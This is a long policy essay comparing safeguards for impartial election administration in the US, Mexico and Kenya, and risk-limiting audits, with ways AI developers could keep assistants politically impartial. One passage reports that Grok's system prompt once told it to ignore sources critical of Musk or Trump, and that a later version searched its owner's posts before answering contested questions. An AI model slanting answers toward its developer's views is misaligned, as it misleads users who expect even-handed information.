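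In 2018 Brian Kemp, the Republican secretary of state in Georgia, was one of two secretaries of state who oversaw elections in which they were running for governor. His opponent was the Democrat Stacey Abrams. Former president Jimmy Carter, a Georgian who had spent years observing elections abroad, asked Kemp to step aside as secretary of state. Two days before the vote, Kemp's office announced that it was investigating the state Democratic Party over an alleged attempt to hack the voter registration system. State investigators later closed the case without charging anyone. Kemp won by about 55,000 votes and resigned as secretary of state two days after the election. Nobody has shown that his control of the office changed the result, but he had used its authority against his opponent's party just before people voted.

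Kansas Secretary of State Kris Kobach finished election night in the Republican primary for governor fewer than 200 votes ahead of Governor Jeff Colyer, who accused him of giving counties wrong advice about which mail ballots to count. Kobach eventually recused himself and handed his duties to a deputy he had appointed, although Colyer wanted the attorney general to take over. Kobach won by 343 votes. Kansas had a similar conflict in 2026, when Secretary of State Scott Schwab ran for governor (Hills, 2026, *Who's running for Kansas secretary of state in 2026?*).

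Recusal works only if the replacement has no reason to want the same result. Crawford had backed the same candidate as the man he replaced, and the deputy who replaced Kobach owed him his job. It would be better for the law to name the replacement before anyone knows who will need one.

Some reformers want to prevent these conflicts by restricting officials' political activity. Election Reformers Network's *Options for Secretary of State Reform* proposes ethics laws that would stop chief election officers from publicly endorsing candidates. Cerrone, who works for the same campaign group, also suggests barring them from running for higher office while in office and shortly afterwards. The group studied the years from 2000 to 2020 and found that appointed secretaries of state were only a third as likely to endorse a candidate in an election they oversaw as those who had won the job under a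 party label.

A ban on endorsements would block some that are useful to voters, such as an endorsement that goes against the speaker's own party and comes from someone who has done the job. South Dakota's Republican secretary of state, Monae Johnson, once questioned vote-counting machines. *How Monae Johnson went from MAGA darling to endorsing a Democrat* (Huseman, 2026) reports that after four years in the job she was defending them, and that she endorsed the Democrat Terrence Davis to succeed her. But someone would have to decide which endorsements were useful enough to exempt, so a ban without exceptions is probably better.

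### Public support for nonpartisan selection

In a 2024 MIT poll that Cerrone cites, 76% of Americans surveyed, including 79% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans, supported choosing election officials on a nonpartisan basis. *National Poll on Election Administration* (Balas, 2022) reports that more than two-thirds of 1,498 likely voters found it difficult to trust the impartiality of an official elected with a party's support. Only 55% thought their own state's officials would settle an election dispute fairly. *4 in 5 Arizona voters in ASU survey favor nonpartisan primary system* (Arizona State University, 2023) reports that voters also disliked officials overseeing decisions that might affect those officials' own elections.

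Balas's poll was for Election Reformers Network, and few people will tell a pollster that they want partisan election officials. A harder question would be whether they would give up electing the secretary of state to get a nonpartisan one. Taking party labels off the ballot may not change much, because parties can still endorse and fund the candidates.

The close-election study of county clerks found no noticeable advantage for the clerk's party, so the argument for reform can't rest on proof that partisan officials usually tilt results. The argument is stronger for state officials, whom the study didn't cover. It also rests on trust, since even a scrupulous official running for governor can't prove that ambition didn't affect a close decision.

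### Governments that buy AI

An AI developer is usually a private company, so it is formally more independent of government than almost any election authority, but governments are also its customers and regulators. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The models must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty, and they must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into the answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. If an agency ends a contract because the supplier broke these terms, the supplier pays for removing the system.

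Much of this resembles what the companies already ask of their models. But the order gives only one example of an ideology to avoid, "diversity, equity, and inclusion", and lists unconscious bias and systemic racism among its concepts. Suppose a federal employee asks why election officials replied less often to emails from Latino names. An accurate answer would mention that White and colleagues attributed the gap to implicit bias but did not measure that bias. That answer should pass a test of truthfulness, but a cautious supplier might still train its model to leave the explanation out. A rule that named no side's ideas would put less pressure on suppliers to do this.

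The White House budget office published the implementing guidance in December 2025, and it is milder than the order's title suggests. Agencies must obtain from each supplier an acceptable-use policy, a summary of how the model works and was tested, instructions for users, and a way to report bad answers. For some purchases they can ask for more, such as training details and bias test results. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures, and they must put the principles into new contracts and, where practicable, existing ones. The requirements don't regulate what assistants tell the general public, although a developer may find it easier to train one model for everybody. A president can rewrite or revoke the order without Congress.

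Asking for documents is a sensible way to check for slant, and it leaves developers plenty of freedom. But the officials who decide whether a model is neutral work for a president who belongs to one of the parties. An election commission set up that way would do badly on Cheeseman and Elklit's test, whichever party held the presidency.

The direct financial pressure is probably small, since OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their assistants to federal agencies for $1 in August 2025. But governments have other ways to hurt a company. In February 2026, Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to drop its limits on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge temporarily blocked the order the following month. The dispute wasn't about slanted answers, but other developers will have noticed how quickly an important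 customer can turn hostile.

Governments can also object to particular answers. In July 2025 Missouri's Republican attorney general, Andrew Bailey, demanded information from Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI because chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. An assistant has good reasons to avoid such a ranking, but it should not avoid one because of a demand from a partisan official with legal powers. China goes much further. Since 2023 its rules have required generative AI services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values".

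### Developers with a stake in the election

Joseph points out that independence differs from impartiality, since an election authority free of government control can still favour a party. Similarly, an AI developer that resisted pressure from every government would still have its own interests, particularly in how governments regulate AI.

AI companies and their leaders put large sums into the 2026 elections, on opposing sides of the debate over AI regulation. Leading the Future, a political fund that favours light national regulation over separate state laws, raised about $125 million in 2025. Its main backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave in a personal capacity. Meta committed about $65 million to its own political groups, mostly for state races. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates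 who want stronger AI safeguards. These figures date from early in the campaign, so they probably understate the final totals.

Leading the Future and Public First Action each support both Democrats and Republicans, so their disagreement is mainly about AI policy. Some AI leaders have backed a party more directly. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to a fund that supports Trump. xAI's founder, Elon Musk, spent more than $250 million in 2024 to help elect Trump and other Republicans, and gave $10 million in early 2026 to support a Republican Senate candidate in Kentucky.

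Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who sponsored an AI safety law, ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in 2026. Leading the Future paid for advertising against him, and a group linked to Public First Action spent money in his favour. The president of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had helped to fund his opponents, while Anthropic, which makes Claude, had helped to fund his supporters. Nothing suggests that either assistant slanted its answers to voters who asked about Bores, but an election official with the same connections would face calls to step aside.

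Grok shows that an owner's views can affect an assistant's answers. In February 2025 users found that its system prompt included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation. xAI removed the instruction and said that an employee had added it without approval. An assistant can also defer to its developer without being told to. In July users noticed that a new version of Grok sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering questions on subjects such as the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. According to xAI, the model had reasoned that, as xAI's product, it should find out what the company or its owner thought. The company then changed the prompt.

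### Which safeguards could carry over?

Disclosure is the easiest practice to copy. When a user asks about AI regulation, or about a politician the developer has spent money to help or oppose, the assistant could mention the connection in a sentence. It would need an up-to-date list of donations by the company and its senior leaders, because a model's training data is often months old. The assistant should mention the connection only when it is relevant, since users would soon ignore a warning on every political answer.

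Disclosing a conflict of interest doesn't remove it, and can make advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had people estimate the value of jars of coins with help from advisers who earned more if the estimates were high. When advisers had to disclose this, they gave more exaggerated advice, and the estimators did not discount it enough. An assistant may not react as those advisers did, but its developer's staff might become less careful once a disclosure notice was in place.

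Separating staff is closer to what election authorities do. Employees who lobby governments or manage political donations should have no say over training examples, system prompts or the grading of answers about AI policy. If they think an answer is wrong, they can use the same complaint form as the public. The developer could also publish its reasons whenever it changes a political instruction. These measures would constrain middle managers, but only weakly constrain a chief executive who runs both departments.

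A company could help protect the person responsible for political standards from pressure with a fixed term, a guaranteed budget and a rule against dismissal except for misconduct. Meta did something similar for content moderation when it created its Oversight Board, which it funds through a separate trust. However, a body with these protections may still have no power over the most important decisions. The board can overturn Meta's decisions about individual posts, but it could not stop Meta from announcing in January 2025 that it would end its American fact-checking programme and loosen its rules on hateful conduct. The board later criticised Meta for acting hastily.

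Formal powers may also fail when someone uses them. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, which had full legal authority over the company, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Most employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. Whether or not the dismissal was wise, it showed that the board's independence depended on people it did not control.

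An AI developer can recuse itself from questions about the company by letting outsiders whom it can't dismiss write the assistant's guidelines for these questions and grade its answers. The assistant can't recuse itself in the ordinary sense, because refusing to answer would leave users without help on an important subject, and passing the question to another model from the same company would be like Kobach handing his duties to his deputy. The outsiders could ask the assistant to assess a safety failure at its own developer and the same failure at a competitor, then compare how severe the two answers are. They could also ask for the best case for and against an AI law that the developer supports, and check whether the assistant puts the same effort into both.

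## Does it help to have rival parties share the work?

When rival parties share election work, each can catch the other cheating, and each has less reason to reject the result. They can also block each other until nothing gets done. Whether sharing the work helps depends largely on which parties are included and what happens when they disagree.

### Exclusion, balance and lot

An election authority can exclude people with party ties, balance them against one another, or choose people by lot.

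Canada relies on keeping partisans out, and its chief electoral officer may not even vote in federal elections. Exclusion can protect officials from pressure as well as suspicion. Butler and Harden (2024), in *Can Institutional Reform Protect Election Certification?*, argue that nonpartisan certification would shield results from pressures that might lead politicians to try to overturn them. But people without party ties still have opinions, and they may know little about campaigning. Britain's Electoral Commission used to exclude anyone with recent party ties. After critics complained that its members lacked political experience, a 2009 law added four commissioners nominated by the parties, including one for the smaller parties. Thompson mentions another possible drawback of exclusion in the Democracy Reform Primer Series' *Nonpartisan Election Officials*: partisan officials may be especially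 good at persuading their own party's voters that an election was fair.

Colorado has judges from different parties share the work of checking questionable signatures on mail ballots. An election judge, the state's term for a poll worker, first compares the signature on the envelope with those on file. If it doesn't seem to match, two more judges from different parties look at it together. The county holds the ballot back only if both of them reject the signature, and it then gives the voter a chance to confirm that the signature is theirs. If the two judges disagree, the ballot counts, so neither party can reject a ballot alone.

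Mexico's National Electoral Institute staffs polling places by lot. Before a federal election, it draws a month and then selects 13% of the voters in each small electoral section, all of them born in that month or the next. Its staff visit these people and train those who are eligible and willing. Party leaders can't serve. The institute then draws a letter to decide whose surnames come first, and gives the more demanding jobs to people with more schooling. If someone doesn't turn up on election day, a substitute or, if necessary, a voter from the queue takes over.

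A party can't easily plant its own people in this system, because nobody knows in advance whom the institute will draw. However, a lottery doesn't guarantee a mixture in every polling place. Suppose that four people staff a polling place, that a share p of local voters supports one party, and that everyone else supports another. The chance that all four support the same party is

p⁴ + (1 − p)⁴

If four vote counters are drawn at random from the supporters of two parties, the chance that all four support the same party is 12.5% where the parties are equally popular and 41% where one has 80% support. The one-sided teams should roughly cancel out across the country, but that won't reassure a voter whose ballot is counted by four opponents. Many people also decline to serve, so those who count the votes are not quite a random sample. Recruiting from both parties guarantees a mixed team, but it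 requires the authority to choose people because they are partisans.

### Mexico's party-sponsored councillors

Excluding partisans from control of elections seemed to work at the Mexican institute's predecessor, the Federal Electoral Institute (IFE). The Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) had governed Mexico for decades, and its own interior minister was in charge of elections. A 1996 reform removed the minister and gave control of the IFE's governing council to nine voting councillors with no party affiliation. The PRI then lost its majority in the lower house of Congress in 1997 and the presidency in 2000, and accepted both defeats.

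*Partisanship in non-partisan electoral agencies and democratic compliance* (Estévez, Magar and Rosas, 2008) argues that the council's success was really due to balance between the parties. Appointing councillors took a two-thirds vote in the lower house. Under an informal agreement, each participating party proposed councillors roughly in proportion to its seats and could veto the others' nominees, and no party got a majority. In 1996 the PRI and the left-wing Party of the Democratic Revolution (PRD) sponsored three councillors each, the conservative National Action Party (PAN) sponsored two, and a small party sponsored one. Even when a party proposed people who had never been members, it was unlikely to choose ones who disagreed with it about election law.

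The paper examines 1,699 council votes between 1996 and 2006. Councillors were unanimous in 57% of them, and two or more voted against the majority in fewer than 16%. To see how councillors divided when they disagreed, the researchers used a statistical model that places people who often vote together close to each other on a single scale. Councillors with the same sponsor tended to be close together. If sponsorship had no effect, differences this large between the parties' groups would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. Estévez and his co-authors count 18 of the 20 councillors as aligned with their sponsors.

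That count is a little too high. In the first council, the PRI's three councillors all voted the same way on 90% of contested votes and the PAN's two on 89%, but the PRD's three did so on just 8%. Two of the PRD's choices ended up at opposite ends of the scale. We also can't tell from the votes whether parties pressured councillors or chose people who already agreed with them.

Other features of the system encouraged compromise. Much of the council's work was applying laws that the parties had already agreed on. A party that lost a vote could appeal to an electoral court. Any two of the three largest parties also had enough votes in the lower house to begin impeaching a councillor, so a councillor who always helped one party would have risked impeachment. The researchers found 41 threats of impeachment in one newspaper's archive.

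The arrangement broke down in 2003, when the parties had to choose a new council. The PRD demanded the council's presidency as part of its share, the talks collapsed, and the other large parties, the PRI and the PAN, went ahead without the PRD. They sponsored four councillors each, and a small ally sponsored the ninth. In 2006 the PRD's candidate, Andrés Manuel López Obrador, lost the presidential election by about half a percentage point and refused to concede. Afterwards, half of PRD voters disputed that Mexico was a democracy, compared with 16% of PAN voters.

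Yet the council that the PRD rejected voted less along party lines than the earlier one. The PRI's councillors were united in only 35% of contested votes and the PAN's in 28%. Larger groups divide more easily, but the PRI's had grown by only one member, so size can't explain most of the change. The PRD seems to have objected more to having nobody there to watch the councillors than to their conduct. In a later presentation, Estévez and colleagues described the theory that partial councillors can make an institute impartial if they balance each other.

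This is one country and one lost election, and López Obrador might have rejected such a narrow defeat even if there had been a PRD councillor. In a follow-up, Magar, Rosas and Estévez (2022) describe their evidence as "generally, but not entirely, consistent" with the theory. Still, the case shows that councillors can have leanings and vote accordingly without losing the acceptance of the parties bound by the results.

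The two-thirds rule protects the opposition only while the government lacks two-thirds of the votes. In April 2026 the lower house approved three new councillors for the present institute by 334 votes to 127, as The Rio Times (2026) reported. A coalition led by Morena, the party that López Obrador founded after leaving the PRD, supplied the majority. The new councillors will serve until 2035.

### Deadlock at the Federal Election Commission

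The US Federal Election Commission (FEC) enforces the law on raising and spending campaign money, but it doesn't run elections. It is the best-known American parity body, meaning one in which rival parties hold equal numbers of places. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress designed it this way in the 1970s to guard against partisan enforcement. The FEC has six members, no more than three of whom can belong to one party, and it needs four votes to open an investigation, issue an advisory opinion or make a regulation (Garrett, 2025, *Federal Election Commission*). If three Democrats vote to investigate a campaign and three Republicans vote against, there is no investigation.

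When the parties disagree about a ballot in Colorado, officials count it, while the FEC takes no action against the accused campaign when the parties disagree about a case. The FEC's rule makes it almost impossible for one party to use campaign law against the other, but it also lets either party block enforcement.

Figures on how often the FEC deadlocks vary widely because people count different things. The Washington Times (2012) reported that it deadlocked on 1% of enforcement votes in the four years to 2007 and on more than 13% in the next four. Of the 451 cases that commissioners discussed in closed session from April 2019 onwards and that had ended by May 2023, 64% had at least one deadlocked vote, in which neither side got four votes. In 14% of the cases, every vote on the substance deadlocked.

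In *Supplemental Responses*, Republican commissioners Cooksey, Dickerson and Trainor dispute what these figures mean. They point out that members often force a vote they expect to lose, to put their position on record, and then agree on the outcome. The figures also omit 168 easier cases that commissioners settled without discussion. Including those would reduce the 64% to 47% and the 14% to 10%. Cooksey (2023), in *Written Testimony of Sean J. Cooksey*, described the same kind of record to Congress more favourably, as bipartisan agreement in 90% of more than 500 cases since 2021.

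Commissioners can also agree to do nothing, so a high rate of agreement doesn't mean that they enforce the law. The Federal Election Commission's *Responses to Questions from the Minority Members* (2025) reports that, in cases that closed in the 2024 financial year, commissioners approved six of the 27 investigations that the agency's lawyers recommended. They were more willing to negotiate settlements, approving 26 of the 35 that the lawyers recommended. Some of the refusals may have been right, and not all of them were necessarily deadlocks, but six out of 27 is a low approval rate for investigations recommended by an enforcement agency's own lawyers.

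People who have served on the commission disagree about what causes its deadlocks. In The New York Times' *The Senate confirmed three people to the Federal Election Commission*, the former Republican commissioner Caroline Hunter attributed them to the bipartisan structure. Ellen Weintraub, a Democrat, and Trevor Potter, a former Republican commissioner, blamed some Republicans' lack of interest in enforcing the law against candidates of either party. The rise in deadlocks after 2007 favours Weintraub and Potter's explanation, or at least suggests that the structure doesn't cause deadlocks on its own, because the FEC had the same structure when they were rare. Balance works better when both sides accept that there should be rules, even if they disagree about who broke them.

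The FEC now has too few commissioners to take any action that requires four votes, which is a worse problem than deadlock. President Trump removed Weintraub in early 2025, which she and Democratic senators called illegal, and the three Republicans resigned at various points that year, leaving two Democrats. In April 2026 one of them, Shana Broussard, wrote in *Statement on One Year Without Quorum* that six commissioners would be best, "but we'll take four". Greenwood (2026) reports in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* that by December more than 300 enforcement cases were waiting, and about a third were approaching the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties.

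Trump nominated two Republicans in February 2026. In Senator Alex Padilla's *Padilla, Schumer, Colleagues Blast Trump for Nominating Only Republican Commissioners*, Democrats complained that he had ignored the custom of nominating people from both parties together. The Senate was due to vote on the two nominees on 7 December 2026 and seemed likely to confirm them. With only four members, the FEC would need all of them to agree before it could act, so any single commissioner could block anything. A parity body therefore needs protection against empty seats, such as a deadline after which a party's congressional leaders can fill its vacancies temporarily. (In the FEC's case, the Constitution might not allow this, since the Supreme Court struck down congressional appointments to the commission in 1976.)

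### Does sharing the work raise trust?

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment by Cao and Athey, in which messages about bipartisan oversight raised trust but slightly lowered turnout. The experiment changed what people heard about oversight, not how the elections were staffed. It shows that people like the idea of shared control, but it doesn't show how they would react to seeing it in their own polling place.

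*When Do Voters See Fraud?* reports an experiment in Malawi and Kenya that showed voters the vote counts of imaginary polling places and varied who had signed them. Voters were more likely to consider a count reliable if a party's agent had signed it, and the signature of an election official or a nonpartisan observer also helped. These preferences did not depend on the voters' own party. In the United States, Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues found in *What Effect do Audits Have on Voter Confidence?* that how officials conduct an audit matters much more to people than what it finds, unless it uncovers exceptionally large errors.

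A better test would randomly assign two-party teams to some polling places and ordinary teams to others, then survey the people who voted there. It would also have to check whether voters noticed the difference. Voters can't tell which party an unfamiliar poll worker supports, so officials might have to advertise the balance to gain much trust from it.

### People without a seat

A body with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans leaves out the more than 40% of Americans who call themselves independents. In practice, Democrats and Republicans have nearly always held all the FEC's seats. Garrett names one recent exception, Steven Walther, who described himself as an independent. A Democratic senator had recommended him, and he often voted with the Democrats.

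Giving the two large parties equal power stops either from exploiting the other, but it does not stop them from acting together against everybody else. For years, minor parties complained to the FEC about the private commission that organised presidential debates. The heads of the Democratic and Republican parties had founded it, and it admitted only candidates who averaged at least 15% in national polls. The FEC rejected the complaints, and rejected them again after a federal judge ordered it to reconsider in 2017. An appeals court upheld the second decision in 2020. The FEC may well have been right about the law, but no commissioner came from a party that the 15% rule kept out.

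Mexico now gives every registered party a representative on its electoral institute's council, according to the Baker Institute's *Mexico's Electoral Authorities*. These representatives can speak but not vote, so small parties can raise objections without being able to stop the work. In Minnesota, most members of the recount board were judges rather than party delegates, which also avoided a strict two-party split.

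### Rating an assistant's answers across party lines

AI developers pay people to grade their models' answers, and those people have political opinions too. Excluding everyone with opinions would leave no graders. A developer could instead recruit equal numbers of graders from the left and the right, ask them whether each answer is fair, and use the lower of the two groups' approval rates as the score. An answer that 90% of one group and 40% of the other consider fair would score 40, while one that 70% of each consider fair would score 70.

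Choosing the graders by lot would stop the developer from picking sympathetic ones. But small random panels can be one-sided, as Mexico's polling staff can be, so drawing at random within each political group would be better. Independents and supporters of smaller parties should have their own groups.

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, does something similar without asking about anyone's party. Volunteers write short notes on posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes. X shows a note to all users only if it appeals to raters who usually disagree. Stefan Wojcik and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the basic model, which predicts how each person will rate each note:

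predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

A rating of 1 means "helpful" and 0 means "not helpful". μ is the overall mean. The rater term iᵤ is higher for people who rate every note generously. The note term iₙ measures how helpful the note seems after allowing for the other terms. The viewpoint factors, fᵤ for the rater and fₙ for the note, can be positive or negative. Their product raises the predicted rating when they have the same sign and lowers it when they have opposite signs.

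A computer finds the values that best fit all the ratings, so raters who tend to like the same notes end up with similar viewpoint factors. The calculation penalises large values, more heavily for the note term than for the viewpoint factors. So if shared politics can explain a note's popularity, the viewpoint factors will account for most of it and the note term will stay low. The basic version of the system shows a note when its note term reaches about 0.40.

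Suppose 100 people rate two notes. Ninety lean left and each have a viewpoint factor of −1, and ten lean right and each have a factor of +1. To keep the arithmetic simple, let μ be 0.3 and every rater term be 0, and ignore the penalties.

| | Note that one side likes | Note that both sides like |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating from the left | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Average rating from the right | 0.0 | 0.8 |
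| Average of all 100 ratings | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Note's viewpoint factor | −0.5 | 0.0 |
| Note term | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Does X show it? | No | Yes |

For the one-sided note, the model predicts 0.3 + 0.2 + (−1 × −0.5) = 1.0 from the left and 0.3 + 0.2 + (1 × −0.5) = 0.0 from the right, which matches the ratings. The note would have won a simple vote because most of the raters were on the left. But its popularity depended on which side the rater was on, so its note term is only 0.2, and would stay at 0.2 even if another thousand left-leaning raters liked it.

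A developer could use the note term to grade an assistant's political answers, or even as a reward in training. Since 2025, X has let AI systems write notes, which people still rate, and *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposes training the note-writing models on those ratings. Such a model might learn to write more fairly, but it might also learn to use soothing phrases that people on both sides like, whether or not the note is accurate.

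The model infers viewpoints from ratings, so it doesn't need party labels and can include independents. But the basic version has only one viewpoint factor, which captures whatever divides the raters most. If that is the left-right divide, a note that both left and right like can pass even when a smaller group has good reason to object.

Developers also need to decide what happens when graders disagree. If the assistant declined a question whenever graders split, either side could keep it from discussing a subject by disapproving of every answer, much as three commissioners can stop an FEC investigation. Developers would do better to treat a split as a reason to revise the answer or have more people review it, and let the assistant keep helping in the meantime.

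### Outside reviewers with different politics

Some developers have also brought in outsiders with identifiable politics. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) names three organisations that were helping the company review how its models handle freedom of expression, including political conversations. The Future of Free Speech is an independent think tank at Vanderbilt University. The Foundation for American Innovation is a right-leaning think tank that works on technology policy. The Collective Intelligence Project develops ways for the public to influence AI.

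This group is more varied than those most companies consult, but it isn't a parity body. It has no left-leaning counterpart to the Foundation for American Innovation, although some conservatives would probably expect the other two to lean left. Anthropic also chose the reviewers itself. The April announcement included no findings from them and no promise that they could publish criticism without the company's consent. They could still be useful, since people with different politics notice different faults, but outsiders can't yet tell how much influence they have.

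Robby Starbuck, Meta's best-known political reviewer, got the role through a lawsuit. Starbuck, a conservative activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, sued the company in April 2025 because its assistant had falsely said he took part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Meta settled in August, and Starbuck agreed to advise it on reducing political bias and factual errors in its AI.

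Critics objected that Starbuck was a partisan campaigner and accused him of spreading misinformation himself, including about vaccines and transgender people. Starbuck said he wanted AI to be fair to everyone, and Meta said working with him had already helped it improve accuracy and reduce bias. He had found a serious and easily checked error that Meta's own staff had failed to fix, and a company whose employees mostly lean one way may need someone to look for mistakes that hurt the other side. But Meta announced no comparable adviser from the left. Appointing an adviser as part of a legal settlement also sets an awkward precedent by suggesting that political groups can win influence over an assistant by suing its developer.

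Both arrangements would be more convincing if the company let each side's organisations nominate their own reviewers, gave all the reviewers the same answers to examine, and published their reports in full. Disagreements between the reports would be informative, and so would agreement. If reviewers from the left and right independently judged the same paragraph unfair, the company would have little excuse for not changing it.

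### What cross-party agreement can miss

A true statement can fail a test of cross-party approval because one side doesn't want to hear it. In most polls since 2020, only about a third of Republicans have said that Joe Biden legitimately won that year's election. Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans approve of an answer saying he did, while 50% of each party approve of a vague answer saying many people still have questions. A rule that scores each answer by its lower approval rate would give the accurate answer 35 and the vague one 50. The same problem arises whenever one party's supporters reject the answer to a settled question.

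Something like this appears to happen on X. In October 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had unsuccessfully sued the year before, examined 283 misleading posts about the US election for which volunteers had proposed accurate notes. X was not showing the notes to all users on 74% of the posts. Some notes may have had too few ratings, so partisan disagreement may not explain every case. But a system that requires agreement will leave many false claims uncorrected, especially those that matter most to one side.

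People on both sides can also agree on something false. Americans typically guess that foreign aid takes up about a quarter of the federal budget, but the true figure has been around 1%. A balanced panel of graders might approve an answer that repeated that guess.

Developers should therefore check facts first, using evidence and people who know the subject, and then ask a politically mixed group about fairness. The group is better suited to judging whether an answer uses loaded words, leaves out a side's best argument or treats one party's supporters with contempt. If its members object to an accurate statement, the developer can look for a clearer or more respectful way to word it, but should keep the fact in the answer.

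## Does letting outsiders watch and check build trust?

Most voters will never sit on an election board or count a ballot, so their trust depends partly on what election authorities let them see. An authority can publish its rules, let people watch the work, or let them check the result. People can learn from published rules what officials should do, but not whether they did it. Observers can catch officials breaking the rules, although each observer sees only one room and may not understand what is happening there. Checking the result is the most powerful of the three, because people who can redo a count don't have to trust whoever did it first. It is also the hardest to arrange, since votes are secret and there may be millions of them.

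### Kenya's result forms

Kenya lets anyone add up the results from its polling stations to check the official total. Officials at each of about 46,000 stations count the votes by hand and write the totals on Form 34A, which the parties' agents sign. In 2017 the Supreme Court annulled a presidential election partly because the electoral commission had declared a winner before it had all these forms. For the election of 9 August 2022, the commission posted scans of the forms on a public website. The Carter Center (2022), which observed the election, reported that 97.71% were online within 24 hours of the polls closing. The Kenyan observer group ELOG (2022) later put the figure at over 99%.

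Newspapers, broadcasters and volunteers began adding up the forms, but in different orders, so for several days their running totals showed different candidates ahead. This alarmed people, even though the forms were the same. The website also exposed mistakes, such as when staff at one polling station in Migori County sent in the form for a different contest. The commission (IEBC) announced the error and said it would check the paper original with the candidates' agents before replacing the image.

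On 15 August the commission's chair, Wafula Chebukati, declared that William Ruto had won with 50.49% of the vote, against 48.85% for Raila Odinga. Four of the seven commissioners disowned the result. According to The Star (2022), they objected to the "opaque" final phase of verification. They also pointed out that the candidates' percentages added up to 100.01%, and said that the extra 0.01% represented about 142,000 votes. It was actually about 1,400 votes, and it came from rounding. Anyone could check this against the published totals, so the most concrete part of the complaint was quickly refuted.

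Odinga challenged the result in court. One issue in the case was whether the election technology was secure and transparent enough to guarantee accurate, verifiable results (Kenya Law, 2022). The Supreme Court ordered an inspection of the commission's servers and a recount at a few polling stations, and on 5 September it unanimously upheld Ruto's victory. It found no significant differences between the online and paper forms.

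Outsiders could use the forms to check whether the commission had added the polling stations' totals correctly, but not whether the stations had counted correctly. Ruto needed more than half of the vote to avoid a run-off, and about three invented votes for him per polling station would have been enough to hide the need for one. ELOG's estimate, from observers at a sample of polling stations, was consistent with the official result, but its margin of error of about two percentage points was too wide to confirm that Ruto had passed 50%.

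The newspaper Nation used the same forms to raise doubts. Its *Sample of IEBC forms 34A reveals errors in presidential tally* examined 233 of them, about half of one per cent, and reported votes that nobody could account for, which it said might make the final tally wrong. Tired people adding up figures at night make mistakes, and a few hundred forms with errors are weak evidence about who won unless the errors mostly help one candidate.

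The forms also couldn't settle the procedural dispute over whether the chair had treated the other commissioners properly. Odinga said he respected the ruling but disagreed with it, and in 2023 he led protests that included a demand to open the commission's servers. Publishing the forms narrowed what reasonable people could argue about, which is very useful after a close election, but it didn't satisfy the losing side.

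### How a risk-limiting audit works

A risk-limiting audit tests whether a machine or a tired official misread the ballots, which published local totals don't reveal. People examine randomly chosen paper ballots until they have strong evidence that the reported winner won, or until they have counted every ballot by hand. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will stop early if the reported winner actually lost. Lindeman and Stark (2012) warn that people often mistake it for the chance that the final result is wrong. If the original result was right, the audit can't make it wrong.

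The simplest version, a ballot-polling audit, works like this:

1. Officials store the ballots securely and write a manifest, which lists every container and how many ballots it holds. Verified Voting's *Risk-Limiting Audit Methods* (2020) specifies that the manifest must not rely on data from the voting system, since that is what the audit is testing.
2. Once the result is in, officials generate a random number in public, for example by rolling dice. Published software turns the number into a list of ballots to examine, so nobody can know in advance which ones to tamper with.
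3. Staff fetch those ballots and read the votes by eye, while observers look at every ballot and check the reading.
4. The auditors update a running score, which measures how much better the sample fits the reported result than it fits a tie.
5. They stop when the score reaches 1 divided by the risk limit. If it doesn't get there, they draw more ballots, and if necessary count them all. A full count replaces the reported result if the two disagree about who won.

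Suppose that the winner reportedly has 55% of the vote, the loser has 45%, and the risk limit is 5%. The score must then reach 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20. It starts at 1. Each ballot for the winner multiplies it by 0.55 ÷ 0.5 = 1.1, and each ballot for the loser multiplies it by 0.45 ÷ 0.5 = 0.9. After w ballots for the winner and l for the loser,

score = 1.1ʷ × 0.9ˡ

If the first 600 ballots split 330 to 270, matching the reported result, the score is 20.2 and the audit stops. If they split 320 to 280, the score is 2.7. The winner is still ahead in the sample, but a tied election could easily produce a lead that small, so the auditors keep drawing ballots.

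The target of 20 works because a score that starts at 1 and doesn't grow on average has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching it. In a tied election, each draw is equally likely to multiply the score by 1.1 or 0.9, so the score doesn't grow on average. If the reported winner actually lost, the chance of reaching 20 is even lower. Statisticians call this rule BRAVO. *The ATHENA Class of Risk-Limiting Ballot Polling Audits* (Zagórski, McClearn and colleagues, 2020) gives its exact form and describes a newer rule that needs about half as many ballots when officials draw a large batch before checking whether they can stop.

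If the reported result is correct, the average number of ballots that BRAVO needs is approximately

2 × ln(1 ÷ risk limit) ÷ margin²

where ln is the natural logarithm and the margin is the winner's lead as a fraction of the vote. Ottoboni, Bernhard and colleagues (2018), in *Bernoulli Ballot Polling*, use this formula to get about 600 ballots for a 10-point lead and 2,400 for a 5-point lead. The other rows below apply it to different results.

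| Reported result | Lead | Ballots expected at a 5% risk limit |
|---|---|---|
| 60–40 | 20 points | 150 |
| 55–45 | 10 points | 600 |
| 52.5–47.5 | 5 points | 2,400 |
| 51–49 | 2 points | 15,000 |
| 50.5–49.5 | 1 point | 60,000 |

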